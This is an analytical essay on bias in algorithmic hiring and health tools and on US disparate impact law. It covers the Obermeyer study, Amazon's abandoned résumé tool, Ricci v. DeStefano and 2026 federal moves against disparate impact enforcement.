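The best demonstration of the method comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm affected millions of people. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with risk scores in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and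 96th might qualify if a doctor agreed.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. In the highest-risk group, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to the algorithm's use of predicted cost rather than predicted illness. Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Cost may have seemed a sensible substitute for illness because sicker people generally cost more.

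To find out how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. As NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those receiving extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase shows how much need the score had missed, but it comes from the simulation, not from a rebuilt algorithm. The researchers also tested alternative algorithms and found that changing the outcome being predicted reduced the bias, measured as the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score.

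The researchers did not have to prove that anyone was hostile to Black patients. The same mistake would have been far harder to find and correct if thousands of doctors had made it separately, each for their own reasons. But the researchers needed scores, costs and medical records for the same people. Employers seldom have a measure of good work as reliable as a medical record is of illness.

Finding the source of a gap may also leave the main dispute unresolved. Rambachan and colleagues point out that the hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost itself. If so, the algorithm did what they intended, and the dispute is about whether they should have had that goal. An employer could likewise admit that the outcome it chose to predict excludes more women and argue that the business needs that outcome.

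### Race and sex as inputs

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that withholding race and sex from a hiring tool can make discrimination worse when its other inputs are biased. In one of their examples, managers rate salesmen accurately but give every saleswoman the lowest mark. A tool trained without data on sex will use the ratings to predict everyone's sales, because they are accurate for men, and will therefore underrate the women. A tool trained with that data can learn that the ratings predict nothing for women and ignore them when assessing women.

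Recommendation letters raise the same problem. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students, a tool with data on race may detect that those students do better at college than their letters would predict, and correct for it. This works only if college grades measure performance accurately, which they don't if the lecturers who give them are also biased.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on a federal survey that followed students who were in eighth grade in 1988. They simulated a college that admitted the top half of the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone on to four-year colleges. The college ranked the two groups separately and could decide how many to take from each. In every version, 14 per cent of those admitted later earned a grade average below 2.75. With a model that had no access to race, 7 per cent of the admitted students were Black. Adjusting the inputs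 so that both groups had the same averages raised this to 11 per cent, and a model that used race raised it to 19 per cent. High-school results predicted college grades differently for the two groups, so the model without race had misranked many Black students.

The sample of Black students was small, and the study looked at college grades rather than job performance. An employer that copied this approach might also break the law. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that courts would be very uncomfortable with it, and the Supreme Court has since ruled against race-conscious admissions in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023). The result is still useful to investigators because it shows that a tool without access to race can treat Black applicants unfairly.

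### Why a list of inputs can mislead

Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), show how little an investigator may learn from a tool's inputs. They simulated loan decisions using data on Boston-area mortgage applicants. They trained a model to predict default using about fifty facts on each of 2,000 applicants, then tested it on 2,000 others. When they removed race from the inputs, much of the difference in predicted default between white, Black and Hispanic applicants remained. When they also removed the ten facts most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear, because the remaining facts together still revealed much of the same information.

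Gillis and Spiess built their data so that race had no effect on default beyond the applicants' other characteristics, which makes the result of removing race less surprising. But they also cite a study of real mortgages in which excluding race had a limited effect.

Their other experiment poses more of a problem for plaintiffs. They drew ten samples from the same population and used each to train a model that selects only some of the available facts. The models selected considerably different facts, but their predictions for each racial group looked similar. When several facts carry similar information, chance can determine which ones a model uses. A lawyer who blames a disparity on one item in a screener might find that a nearly identical screener produces the same disparity without using that item.

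This weakens the idea that access to a program will reveal the practice responsible for a disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They warn that a trainer selects somewhat arbitrarily among related predictors, and their breakdown concerns the inputs the builder supplied, not those the screener used. But retraining with one change at a time has the same difficulty. If an applicant's postcode and school convey the same information, removing only one of them may change nothing. An expert would have to remove both together, and with fifty inputs there are a great many combinations to try.

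Gillis and Spiess propose examining results instead, through a "discrimination stress test" modelled on the tests regulators use to see how banks would cope in a crisis. A regulator would run each lender's program on the same set of hypothetical applicants before the lender used it, and would keep the set secret so that lenders could not tailor their programs to it. The results can depend heavily on which applicants the regulator chooses. In their simulation, the same program produced similar predictions for different racial groups in the more rural areas around Boston but quite different ones in the more urban Suffolk County.

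The same kind of test would suit hiring software, and it keeps the main advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues claim for algorithms, that anyone with access can rerun them. But someone still has to decide which applicants count as similar. A regulator that compares only people who match on every fact the program uses will never find a disparity. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical method that looks for disparities between similarly qualified people, whatever the decision-maker's intentions and whether or not race was an input. A court would need an accepted measure of who is qualified before it could use the method in hiring.

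### The need for records and access

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, but only with regulation. Employers would have to store the training data, the chosen outcome, the candidate predictors, the training procedure and the screener, and make them available for examination and experiment. Records should also show where a recruiter overrode the score. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. A rejected applicant can question a recruiter under oath, but has very little to examine if there are no records behind a score. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, they add that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination.

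Vendors have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss firms that sell algorithms to public agencies and fear that disclosure would reduce the value of their product, and sellers of hiring software have the same interest. Storing records also costs money, though Kleinberg and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. How much algorithms help in detecting discrimination depends on which records employers keep and allow others to examine.

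A mathematical model suggests that much depends on disclosure. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) imagine a regulator who oversees many employers, some of them prejudiced, and can only forbid them to use certain facts about applicants. When people make the hiring decisions, each additional fact the regulator allows helps unprejudiced employers choose better workers, but it also gives prejudiced ones another way to exclude a group. Some discrimination always remains, because the regulator cannot tell which employers are prejudiced or which facts predict good work.

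If employers use algorithms and disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can see which facts predict good work. It can then make prejudiced employers hire as unprejudiced employers do. In the model, discrimination falls to zero, and the best policy is to let employers use any fact that predicts performance, including race. Without disclosure, the regulator has to treat algorithms much as it treats human recruiters, and loses most of the advantage.

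The zero follows from assuming that applicants with the same observed characteristics are equally productive whatever their group, that those characteristics predict performance in the same way for the employers being compared, and that the regulator can examine everything. No real labour market meets these conditions, but the model supports the narrower claim that the benefit comes from disclosure and not from the algorithm alone.

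### Language models

The argument is hardest to apply to large language models. Kleinberg and colleagues limited their framework to cases where the trainer, the screener and the training data are fixed, stored objects that someone can inspect. In 2019 they said online search and advertising might not qualify, because those systems retrain constantly and may not store each version.

A language model presents another obstacle because it largely cannot be broken down into outcome, predictors and training procedure. The employer never sees the text that the developer used to train it, and the process may include no measure of job performance. An expert therefore cannot retrain the model with sales per hour in place of hours worked, and a court order against the employer would not produce the training data, which the employer does not have.

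Gao and colleagues' tests with paired résumés show that counterfactual queries still work. But Privacy International found that identical résumés can receive different scores, so an expert may need to submit each version many times and compare the averages. The comparison could show, for example, that a white-sounding name would have raised an applicant's chance of passing from 40 to 50 per cent, but not whether the applicant would have passed with that name when they applied.

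The expert also needs the same model, instruction and settings that the employer used. An employer can keep a copy of a downloadable model that it runs on its own computers. If it instead pays for access to a developer's model, the developer may have changed or withdrawn that model by the time of a lawsuit. Asking the model to explain an old score doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation it generates may not describe how it produced the score.

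Employers control the instruction, the job description and the information the model receives about each applicant. An expert can vary these one at a time, such as by removing names and graduation years, and measure how the gap changes. If a gap remains, tracing it further would require the developer's cooperation.

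## The view that algorithms reproduce discrimination and shield it from the law

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that software could make discrimination harder to detect if nobody has to keep or disclose records. Critics of screening tools start from that situation. Solon Barocas, who studies the social effects of computing, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a tool can exclude a protected group without anyone intending it, and that Title VII will often give rejected applicants no remedy. Later critics build on their article, including two law professors, Pauline Kim in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) and Ifeoma Ajunwa in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020).

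These critics do not want employers to give up data. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that abandoning it would be perverse, given how much discrimination remains in human hiring. Kim thinks data can expose bias that managers miss. The company Textio found that phrases such as "mission critical" in a job advertisement seem to reduce the share of women who apply.

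### How bias enters a tool

Bias can enter as soon as the employer chooses the outcome to predict. Suppose a call centre uses a tool to predict how long applicants will stay. If women there have left sooner because shifts changed at short notice and clashed with childcare, the tool will favour men, even if the women handled more calls per hour.

Discrimination can also enter a tool through the way its training records label past cases. If an employer has routinely rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a tool trained on those decisions will tend to reject such applicants too. Likewise, if managers have rated disabled workers below colleagues who did the job no better, a tool trained on those appraisals will treat the ratings as accurate.

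Some people are largely missing from the records, perhaps because the employer seldom hired anyone like them. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm with few successful older employees, whose credentials differ from those of their younger colleagues. High overall accuracy can hide the problem, as some invented figures show. Suppose the records cover 950 younger workers and 50 older ones, and the tool looks for a certificate that most of the good younger workers hold. If it judges 90 per cent of the younger workers correctly but only half of the older ones, which is no better than chance, its overall accuracy is still 88 per cent.

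The choice of which facts to collect can also disadvantage protected groups. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which costs nothing to look up but may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so a tool that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable people among them. An employer might find these people by asking for work samples, but that costs money, and an employer with plenty of applicants may decide not to pay.

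Accurate predictions can also cause harm. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. That distance can be a proxy for race, because many American cities are segregated, and Evolv left it out of its tool. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a fact must track race before using it becomes unacceptable, or how useful it must be to justify the harm. Kim suggests that employers could instead use the finding to offer flexible hours or travel passes to people with long commutes.

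An employer could also discriminate on purpose and hide it, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. A manager who wanted fewer Black workers could search the data for a commuting limit that excluded most of them, then present it as a way to reduce staff turnover. Ajunwa calls this data-laundering and adds that an employer might knowingly train a tool on incomplete records. Barocas and Selbst worried less about masking than about accidental discrimination, because ordinary discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way to hide it.

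Whatever its source, the bias may grow over time. Kim warns that employers have few chances to discover a tool's mistakes. Ajunwa describes a closed loop in which software chooses who sees a job advertisement, sorts the applications and later rates the people hired, and those ratings guide the next round of advertising and selection. A class action against employers that advertised on Facebook described one part of such a loop. An employer could give Facebook a list of its staff, and Facebook would show the advertisement to users who resembled them. The plaintiffs compared this to hiring by word of mouth. In March 2019, Facebook settled with a trade union and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and agreed to change its advertising system.

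### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known example is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on anonymous accounts from five people who knew the project.

Amazon's Edinburgh team began work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people. The company wanted a program that could take 100 résumés and pick out the best five. The program gave candidates one to five stars, as shoppers rate products on Amazon. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught every model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received those résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

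By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system treated men and women differently when it rated candidates for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as writing common kinds of code, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

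Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but nobody could guarantee that they would not disadvantage women in other ways. A more basic problem was that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 after executives lost hope in the project. It kept a much reduced version of the tool for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said that a new team in Edinburgh would try again with a focus on diversity.

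Accounts differ on whether the tool affected anyone. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations.

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman considers such a result virtually guaranteed when a program looks for résumés that resemble those in its training data. Dastin does not specify what outcome Amazon's models predicted, so it is unclear whether the bias came from past hiring decisions, the shortage of women among past applicants, or both.

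The episode partly supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. Amazon found the fault within about a year and could identify some of the words responsible, which would be very hard to do with a recruiter's judgement. But the public didn't learn of it until about three years later, when insiders told a reporter.

### Why a rejected applicant might lose

If an employer regularly used a tool like Amazon's and a woman sued after it rejected her, a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail, because nobody meant to exclude women. Her claim would be stronger if the employer had given the tool each applicant's sex, but this tool inferred it from other words.

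Barocas and Selbst concentrate on disparate impact. They assume an applicant can show that the tool rejects women at a higher rate than men. The employer then has to establish business necessity, and courts disagree about how strict that test is. Some ask only whether a requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers can justify a selection procedure with statistical evidence that it predicts important parts of job performance.

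A trained model will often pass such a test, because its builder designed it to find facts that correlate with good performance. Kim therefore calls it "tautological" to ask whether the model is job related, if "job related" only means correlated with something about the job. She would instead ask why the correlation exists and whether it will hold for new applicants.

Ajunwa describes a client of the employment lawyer Mark Girouard that was considering a résumé-screening tool. An audit of the tool found that its two strongest predictors of good performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Girouard said the correlation might be statistically significant, but it would be difficult to argue that either fact mattered to the work. The client decided not to use the tool.

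Barocas and Selbst describe some discriminatory models as "too good" because they accurately detect differences that earlier inequality has produced. If commuting distance really does predict who will leave, the only dispute is whether staff turnover matters enough to justify using it. Other models are "not good enough" because their data are biased or incomplete. In principle, a plaintiff could challenge these models by proposing a repaired version as a less discriminatory alternative.

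A woman who sues over a hiring algorithm may be unable to identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. If managers' appraisals underrate women, a tool trained on them will underrate women too, and checking it against more of the same appraisals will make it look accurate. She may be able to show that women score badly without finding the cause. If nobody can describe an alternative, a court is unlikely to hold that the employer refused one. The employer may also have bought the tool from a vendor and be unable to fix it.

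An applicant also has to know that the tool exists. ACLU lawyer Goodman and other critics told Dastin that candidates might never find out, and a plaintiffs' lawyer made the same point to Bloomberg Law. Even if she finds out, she lacks the other applicants' results and cannot test an alternative without access to the model or the data.

Ajunwa blames the law more than the software. American courts have long deferred to employers' choice of hiring criteria, even criteria as vague as "cultural fit", and a tool can score applicants on such criteria. She proposes that courts treat an employer's failure to audit its tool and correct any disparate impact as evidence of intent to discriminate, which the employer would have to rebut. She would also give applicants a right to see the information the tool used about them.

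### Kim's reading of Title VII

Kim finds a possible remedy in Section 703(a)(2) of Title VII, which forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected trait. Because screening tools classify people, Kim reads the section as a direct ban on what she calls classification bias, meaning sorting or scoring that worsens disadvantage tied to those traits.

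This reading would shift much of the burden of proof. A plaintiff now has to find the flaw in a model, but under this reading the employer would have to show that its data were accurate and representative and that the model was statistically valid and meaningful. Employers would keep data on race and sex to check for bias, and might use the data in some models. Kim would be more lenient than current law in one respect. An employer could defend a biased tool used at one stage by showing that the whole process produced no disparity, a defence the Supreme Court rejected in Connecticut v. Teal.

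A court might well reject this reading. A judge could hold that the rules Congress wrote in 1991 govern every claim about unintended effects.

Kim herself doubts that lawsuits would be enough. The harm is spread across many applicants, and few could afford to challenge an algorithm. Under strict liability rules, employers might also avoid investigating their tools for fear of finding a disparity. Ajunwa's proposal would reduce that temptation, because failing to audit would itself count against the employer.

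Kim suggested licensing, or rules that apply before an employer uses a tool, and her later work puts more weight on regulation. In *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace* (2025), she argues that giving individuals rights over their data is of limited use because algorithmic discrimination is systemic. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) describes a recent article in which she calls for discrimination law and broader regulatory oversight to work together.

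### Applicants with disabilities

Disability is harder for a statistical model to handle than race or sex. Depression, deafness and a stammer have little in common, and two people with the same condition may need different things from an employer. Even a large company may have records of only a few workers with any one condition, so a tool that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about a particular person.

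An automated interview that scores fluency may reject a man who stammers for a job that involves little speaking. The average score for all disabled applicants could hide this, because it includes people whose disabilities, such as diabetes, would not lower their scores. A timed test might exclude a blind applicant who uses a screen reader, and a penalty for gaps in employment might exclude someone who has had cancer.

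The Americans with Disabilities Act covers hiring criteria that screen out an individual with a disability, so a plaintiff does not always need figures for a whole group. It also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as offering a different test, but applicants may not realise they need an accommodation unless they know what the tool measures. Employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, so they often lack the data to check whether a tool excludes disabled people.

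Tests with invented applicants can fill part of that gap. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write résumés for 100 fictitious candidates, and versions of them that signalled traits such as sex, age or disability. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, then ranked the candidates for five jobs with software typical of current matching systems. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' limits for every trait, although two other measures of the rankings gave borderline results. These findings are mildly reassuring about résumé matching, but a few words on a résumé cannot represent the full range of disabilities, and the experiment did not cover timed tests or video interviews.

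### Replies to the critics

Most of these sources of bias exist in human hiring too. Recruiters favour prestigious universities, managers write unfair appraisals, and a firm that has employed few older people has little experience to judge them by. Ajunwa discusses an article by Alex Miller, who complains that critics rarely ask how well the same decisions would turn out without algorithms. She also cites Stephanie Bornstein, a law professor who believes that properly handled algorithms can suppress stereotypes.

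Ajunwa replies that she can show the law governs algorithms badly without deciding whether they are less biased than people. She quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that a technology can matter to the law without being wholly new if it makes an old problem more important or more widespread. This is a fair defence of her legal argument, but it does not help anyone choose between a tool and a recruiter. Applicants might be better off with a tool that halved discriminatory rejections, even if it made the remaining ones harder to prove.

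The correlation defence works only if courts accept the outcome that the employer chose to predict. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), a company defended its employment tests with a study that compared workers' scores with their supervisors' ratings, but the Supreme Court did not accept the ratings. The company had asked supervisors which of two workers was better, and the Court objected that nobody could tell what they had meant by "better". It also objected that the study covered only experienced white workers, while many of the applicants tested were young, inexperienced and not white. A plaintiff could raise the same objections to a tool trained on managers' appraisals.

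*Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article on data-driven selection, would make this kind of scrutiny standard by requiring employers to analyse the job, identify its essential functions and show that the tool reflects them. But the Court in Albemarle relied on the EEOC's guidelines of the time. If the EEOC goes ahead with its plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the current guidelines, employers may find it easier to argue that a correlation is enough to justify a tool.

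Barocas and Selbst may also have underestimated how often a plaintiff could find an alternative. *Hiring by Algorithm* describes a way to remove a disparity by altering the training data. This could make a tool less accurate, but on one data set it removed the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, and a plaintiff could use such a result to rebut a claim of business necessity. An employer that cannot repair a vendor's product may be able to switch off the feature that causes the disparity, as Workday's customers can with its matching scores, or buy a different product.

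### The predictions of 2016 and 2017

Amazon's experience supported the warning that tools would learn patterns of exclusion from old records, and that deleting a few suspicious terms might not remove them. Derek Mobley's case fits the prediction that applicants would not know what had rejected them. It also fits the prediction that employers would rely on outside vendors, since he is suing Workday rather than the companies that turned him down. Masking is harder to judge, because an employer who hid discrimination well would leave little evidence.

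The prediction about the correlation defence is still largely open. The 2024 and 2025 rulings in Mobley's case did not decide whether a correlation with job performance amounts to business necessity. Mobley got further than the critics' account might suggest, because the court let him proceed without figures for other applicants.

Changes in hiring software have also weakened the defence. Barocas, Selbst and Kim wrote about models trained on an employer's own records, whose scores therefore have some correlation with that employer's measure of success. A general-purpose language model's scores may have no such link to job performance. An employer that uses one cannot cite its training as evidence that the scores predict good work, and would need a separate study to show that they do.

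## The view that unequal outcomes are not in themselves discrimination

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, an employer would not need that separate study. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the office presumes that an employer's selection procedures are related to the job. Like many conservative lawyers, it considers a neutral rule fair if it is applied equally to everyone, whatever the results. They treat a gap between groups as, at most, a clue that somebody may have discriminated on purpose.

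### The case for neutral rules

The office reads Title VII's ban on discrimination "because of" a protected trait as a ban on acting on the trait. On that reading, an employer who ignores race complies even if one race does worse. The Supreme Court interprets the Constitution in a similar way. In Washington v. Davis (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits, it held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it burdens one race more than another. *The Constitutionalization of Disparate Impact* explains that such an effect may still be evidence of a discriminatory purpose.

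The law professor Gail Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, finds it difficult to think of any job qualification that does not have a disparate impact on some group. A strength requirement for warehouse staff, for instance, excludes more women than men. She argues that if employers have to justify every such gap, almost all hiring is presumptively illegal, and the EEOC has great discretion over whom to pursue.

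Proponents of this view fear that employers will protect themselves from liability by counting hires by race. In *How would you avoid disparate impact liability?*, Fa (2014) imagines an employer who gives 100 applicants the same test and hires the 20 with the highest scores. If 60 applicants are white and 40 are Black, and the employer hires 15 white applicants and 5 Black ones, Black applicants are hired at half the rate of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. To raise the ratio above 0.8, the employer would have to hire 7 Black applicants, and so reject two white applicants with higher scores because of their race.

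### Ricci v. DeStefano

The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a city that threw out a test because of its results. New Haven, Connecticut, paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write exams for choosing new fire department lieutenants and captains. The firm interviewed officers, rode along with crews and surveyed staff about the work. It included a high share of minority firefighters in this research so that the questions would not favour white candidates. The written exam counted for 60 per cent of the score and an oral exam for 40 per cent, as the city's contract with the firefighters' union required.

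In late 2003, 118 firefighters took the exams. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 on the study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. He said he studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Impact ratios (Black, Hispanic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 | 6 of 19 | 3 of 15 | 0.54, 0.34 |
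| Captain | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.59, 0.59 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers available, so passing alone did not put a candidate in contention. All ten candidates in contention for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were in contention for the seven captain vacancies.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. A civil service board met five times on the question. The firm defended its exams. A rival consultant thought the 60/40 weighting might explain the gap and suggested testing candidates in simulated emergencies instead, but he also called the exams reasonably good. The board split two to two, so the city discarded the results and promoted nobody. Ricci and 17 other firefighters, all but one of them white, sued for disparate treatment.

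They lost in two lower courts and won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that the city had based its decision on race by rejecting the results because the highest scorers were white. The city argued that it had acted in good faith to avoid a disparate impact claim. Kennedy replied that such a lenient standard would encourage employers to drop sound tests "at the slightest hint of disparate impact". But he allowed that an employer may take race into account to avoid such a claim if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable.

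New Haven did not have a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a disparate-impact case. The racial gap in exam results was large enough for Black firefighters to begin a case, but they could win only if the exams were unrelated to the job or the city had refused an equally valid alternative. Weighting the written exam at 30 per cent would have brought two Black candidates into contention for lieutenant and one for captain, but the city had no evidence that this would identify good officers equally well. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it so that every group has a fair opportunity.

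Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had underestimated the city's legitimate fear of losing a disparate impact suit, the New York Times reported. Justice Samuel Alito suspected a political motive. A pastor who was a valuable ally of the mayor had campaigned against the results, and an email from the mayor's aide suggested that the mayor had made up his mind after the first of the five meetings. If Alito was right, Ricci is a weaker example of the law pushing an employer to count by race, because local politics also influenced the city's decision.

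### The constitutional argument

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority but wrote that its ruling "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court must decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He argued that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not order employers to do it either. In his view, disparate impact law often does this in practice, because it makes employers change their policies based on the racial results. The law does not require quotas, but Scalia thought an employer that designs its hiring to reach a racial target discriminates even without an explicit quota.

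Scalia said the question was "not an easy one". He suggested that the law might be justified if courts used disparities to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. But he doubted that the existing law works this way, because it arguably gives no defence to an employer who can prove that its motives were pure and its actions reasonable.

The Office of Legal Counsel has turned that suggestion into a rule. When a statute might be unconstitutional, lawyers look for a reading that would make it constitutional, and the office concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact is a means of detecting likely intent to discriminate. It relies heavily on Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in the same way. Griggs is hard to reconcile with this reading because the trial court had found no intent to discriminate. The office answers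 that there was a serious risk of such intent. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced its written test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

Both Scalia and the office cite the law professor Richard Primus, who in 2003 explored the idea of disparate impact as a detection device. But Primus concluded that Title VII's disparate impact standards "are not now unconstitutional".

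### What the opinion would change for screening tools

The office sets out three corrections to how the EEOC has applied the law. If a court adopted them, each step of a claim against a screening tool would be harder.

An employer could establish business necessity by showing that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. A language model that compares résumés with a job description would probably pass, even if nobody had checked whether high scorers do the job better. The tool that favoured applicants named Jared might still fail, because the office would allow liability for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job.

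The office would require a plaintiff to show, from the first stage of a lawsuit, that the tool itself caused the gap, rather than unequal schooling or another part of the hiring process. Derek Mobley got past that stage by citing his own rejections, but under the office's standard a judge might demand group figures that applicants rarely have so early.

Any less discriminatory alternative would have to serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. A retrained tool that halved the gap between men and women but predicted sales slightly less accurately would not be enough. An alternative with no drawbacks would still be strong evidence, because the office accepts that refusing one suggests a discriminatory motive. An expert with access to the tool and its data might find such an alternative by retraining the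 tool, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose.

The office does not apply this reasoning to age, which the Constitution treats differently from race. The reasoning would therefore not affect Mobley's age claim.

### Replies to the opinion

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, partly to undo Wards Cove, a ruling that had lightened the employer's burden. The statute's word "necessity" suggests that a practice must be more than convenient. Congress also told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove. Yet the office cites Wards Cove for its rule that an alternative must be equally effective. The passage it cites quotes a 1988 opinion, which predates the cutoff, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

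Other conservatives deny that the 1991 Act settled the question. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, argues that no Congress ever passed disparate impact liability. Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, observes that the Court in Griggs cited only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote that did not explain it. But the majority in Ricci, which included Scalia, said that Congress had "expressly prohibited both types of discrimination" in the 1991 Act.

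The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) disputes the claim that the law makes employers count by race. An employer whose policy screens out a group has to explain why it needs the policy, but does not have to hire more of that group. If it responds by favouring some races, it breaks the ban on disparate treatment, as New Haven did in Ricci. The office draws the opposite lesson from that case. It thinks the case suggests that fear of liability is enough to make employers discriminate, since New Haven did so even though it would probably have won a disparate impact case. One case cannot show how often employers react that way.

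Outcome tests can also catch deliberate discrimination that nobody could otherwise prove, such as the masking that Barocas and Selbst describe. The office agrees, and would still let plaintiffs use statistics as evidence of intent. The disagreement is about unintended exclusion. Under the office's standard, women rejected by a tool like Amazon's could perhaps win by showing that its results were almost random, but they would probably lose if it worked well for men and only moderately well for women.

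For now, employers cannot safely rely on the opinion. It guides federal agencies, but according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), it cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or from states that enforce their own laws. One lawyer told the publication that disputes over employers' current practices are unlikely to reach court before President Trump leaves office. Legal scholars and lawyers expect opponents of disparate impact to use the opinion as a basis for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

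The Supreme Court will first consider a related question, whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse the school district of designing a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect employment law.

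### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The Justice Department and the EEOC dropped the theory from their enforcement work, and the EEOC closed pending charges that depended on it. Applicants who sue must now do so without the agency's investigators.

In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). A filter that rejects everyone with a conviction is among the simplest screening tools, and the Office of Legal Counsel had already named background checks as a practice that courts should presume to be job related.

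The 1978 Uniform Guidelines are next in line for rescission. The office calls their demands on employers unlawful, and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for just one kind of study linking a test to job performance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The proposal was sent by October 2026, and the EEOC does not appear to have completed the rescission by early December.

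The EEOC also wants to stop collecting demographic data on companies' workers. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file a yearly form called the EEO-1. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the form gives the number of men and women in ten broad job categories, and the number of workers of each race and ethnicity. On 21 July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement.

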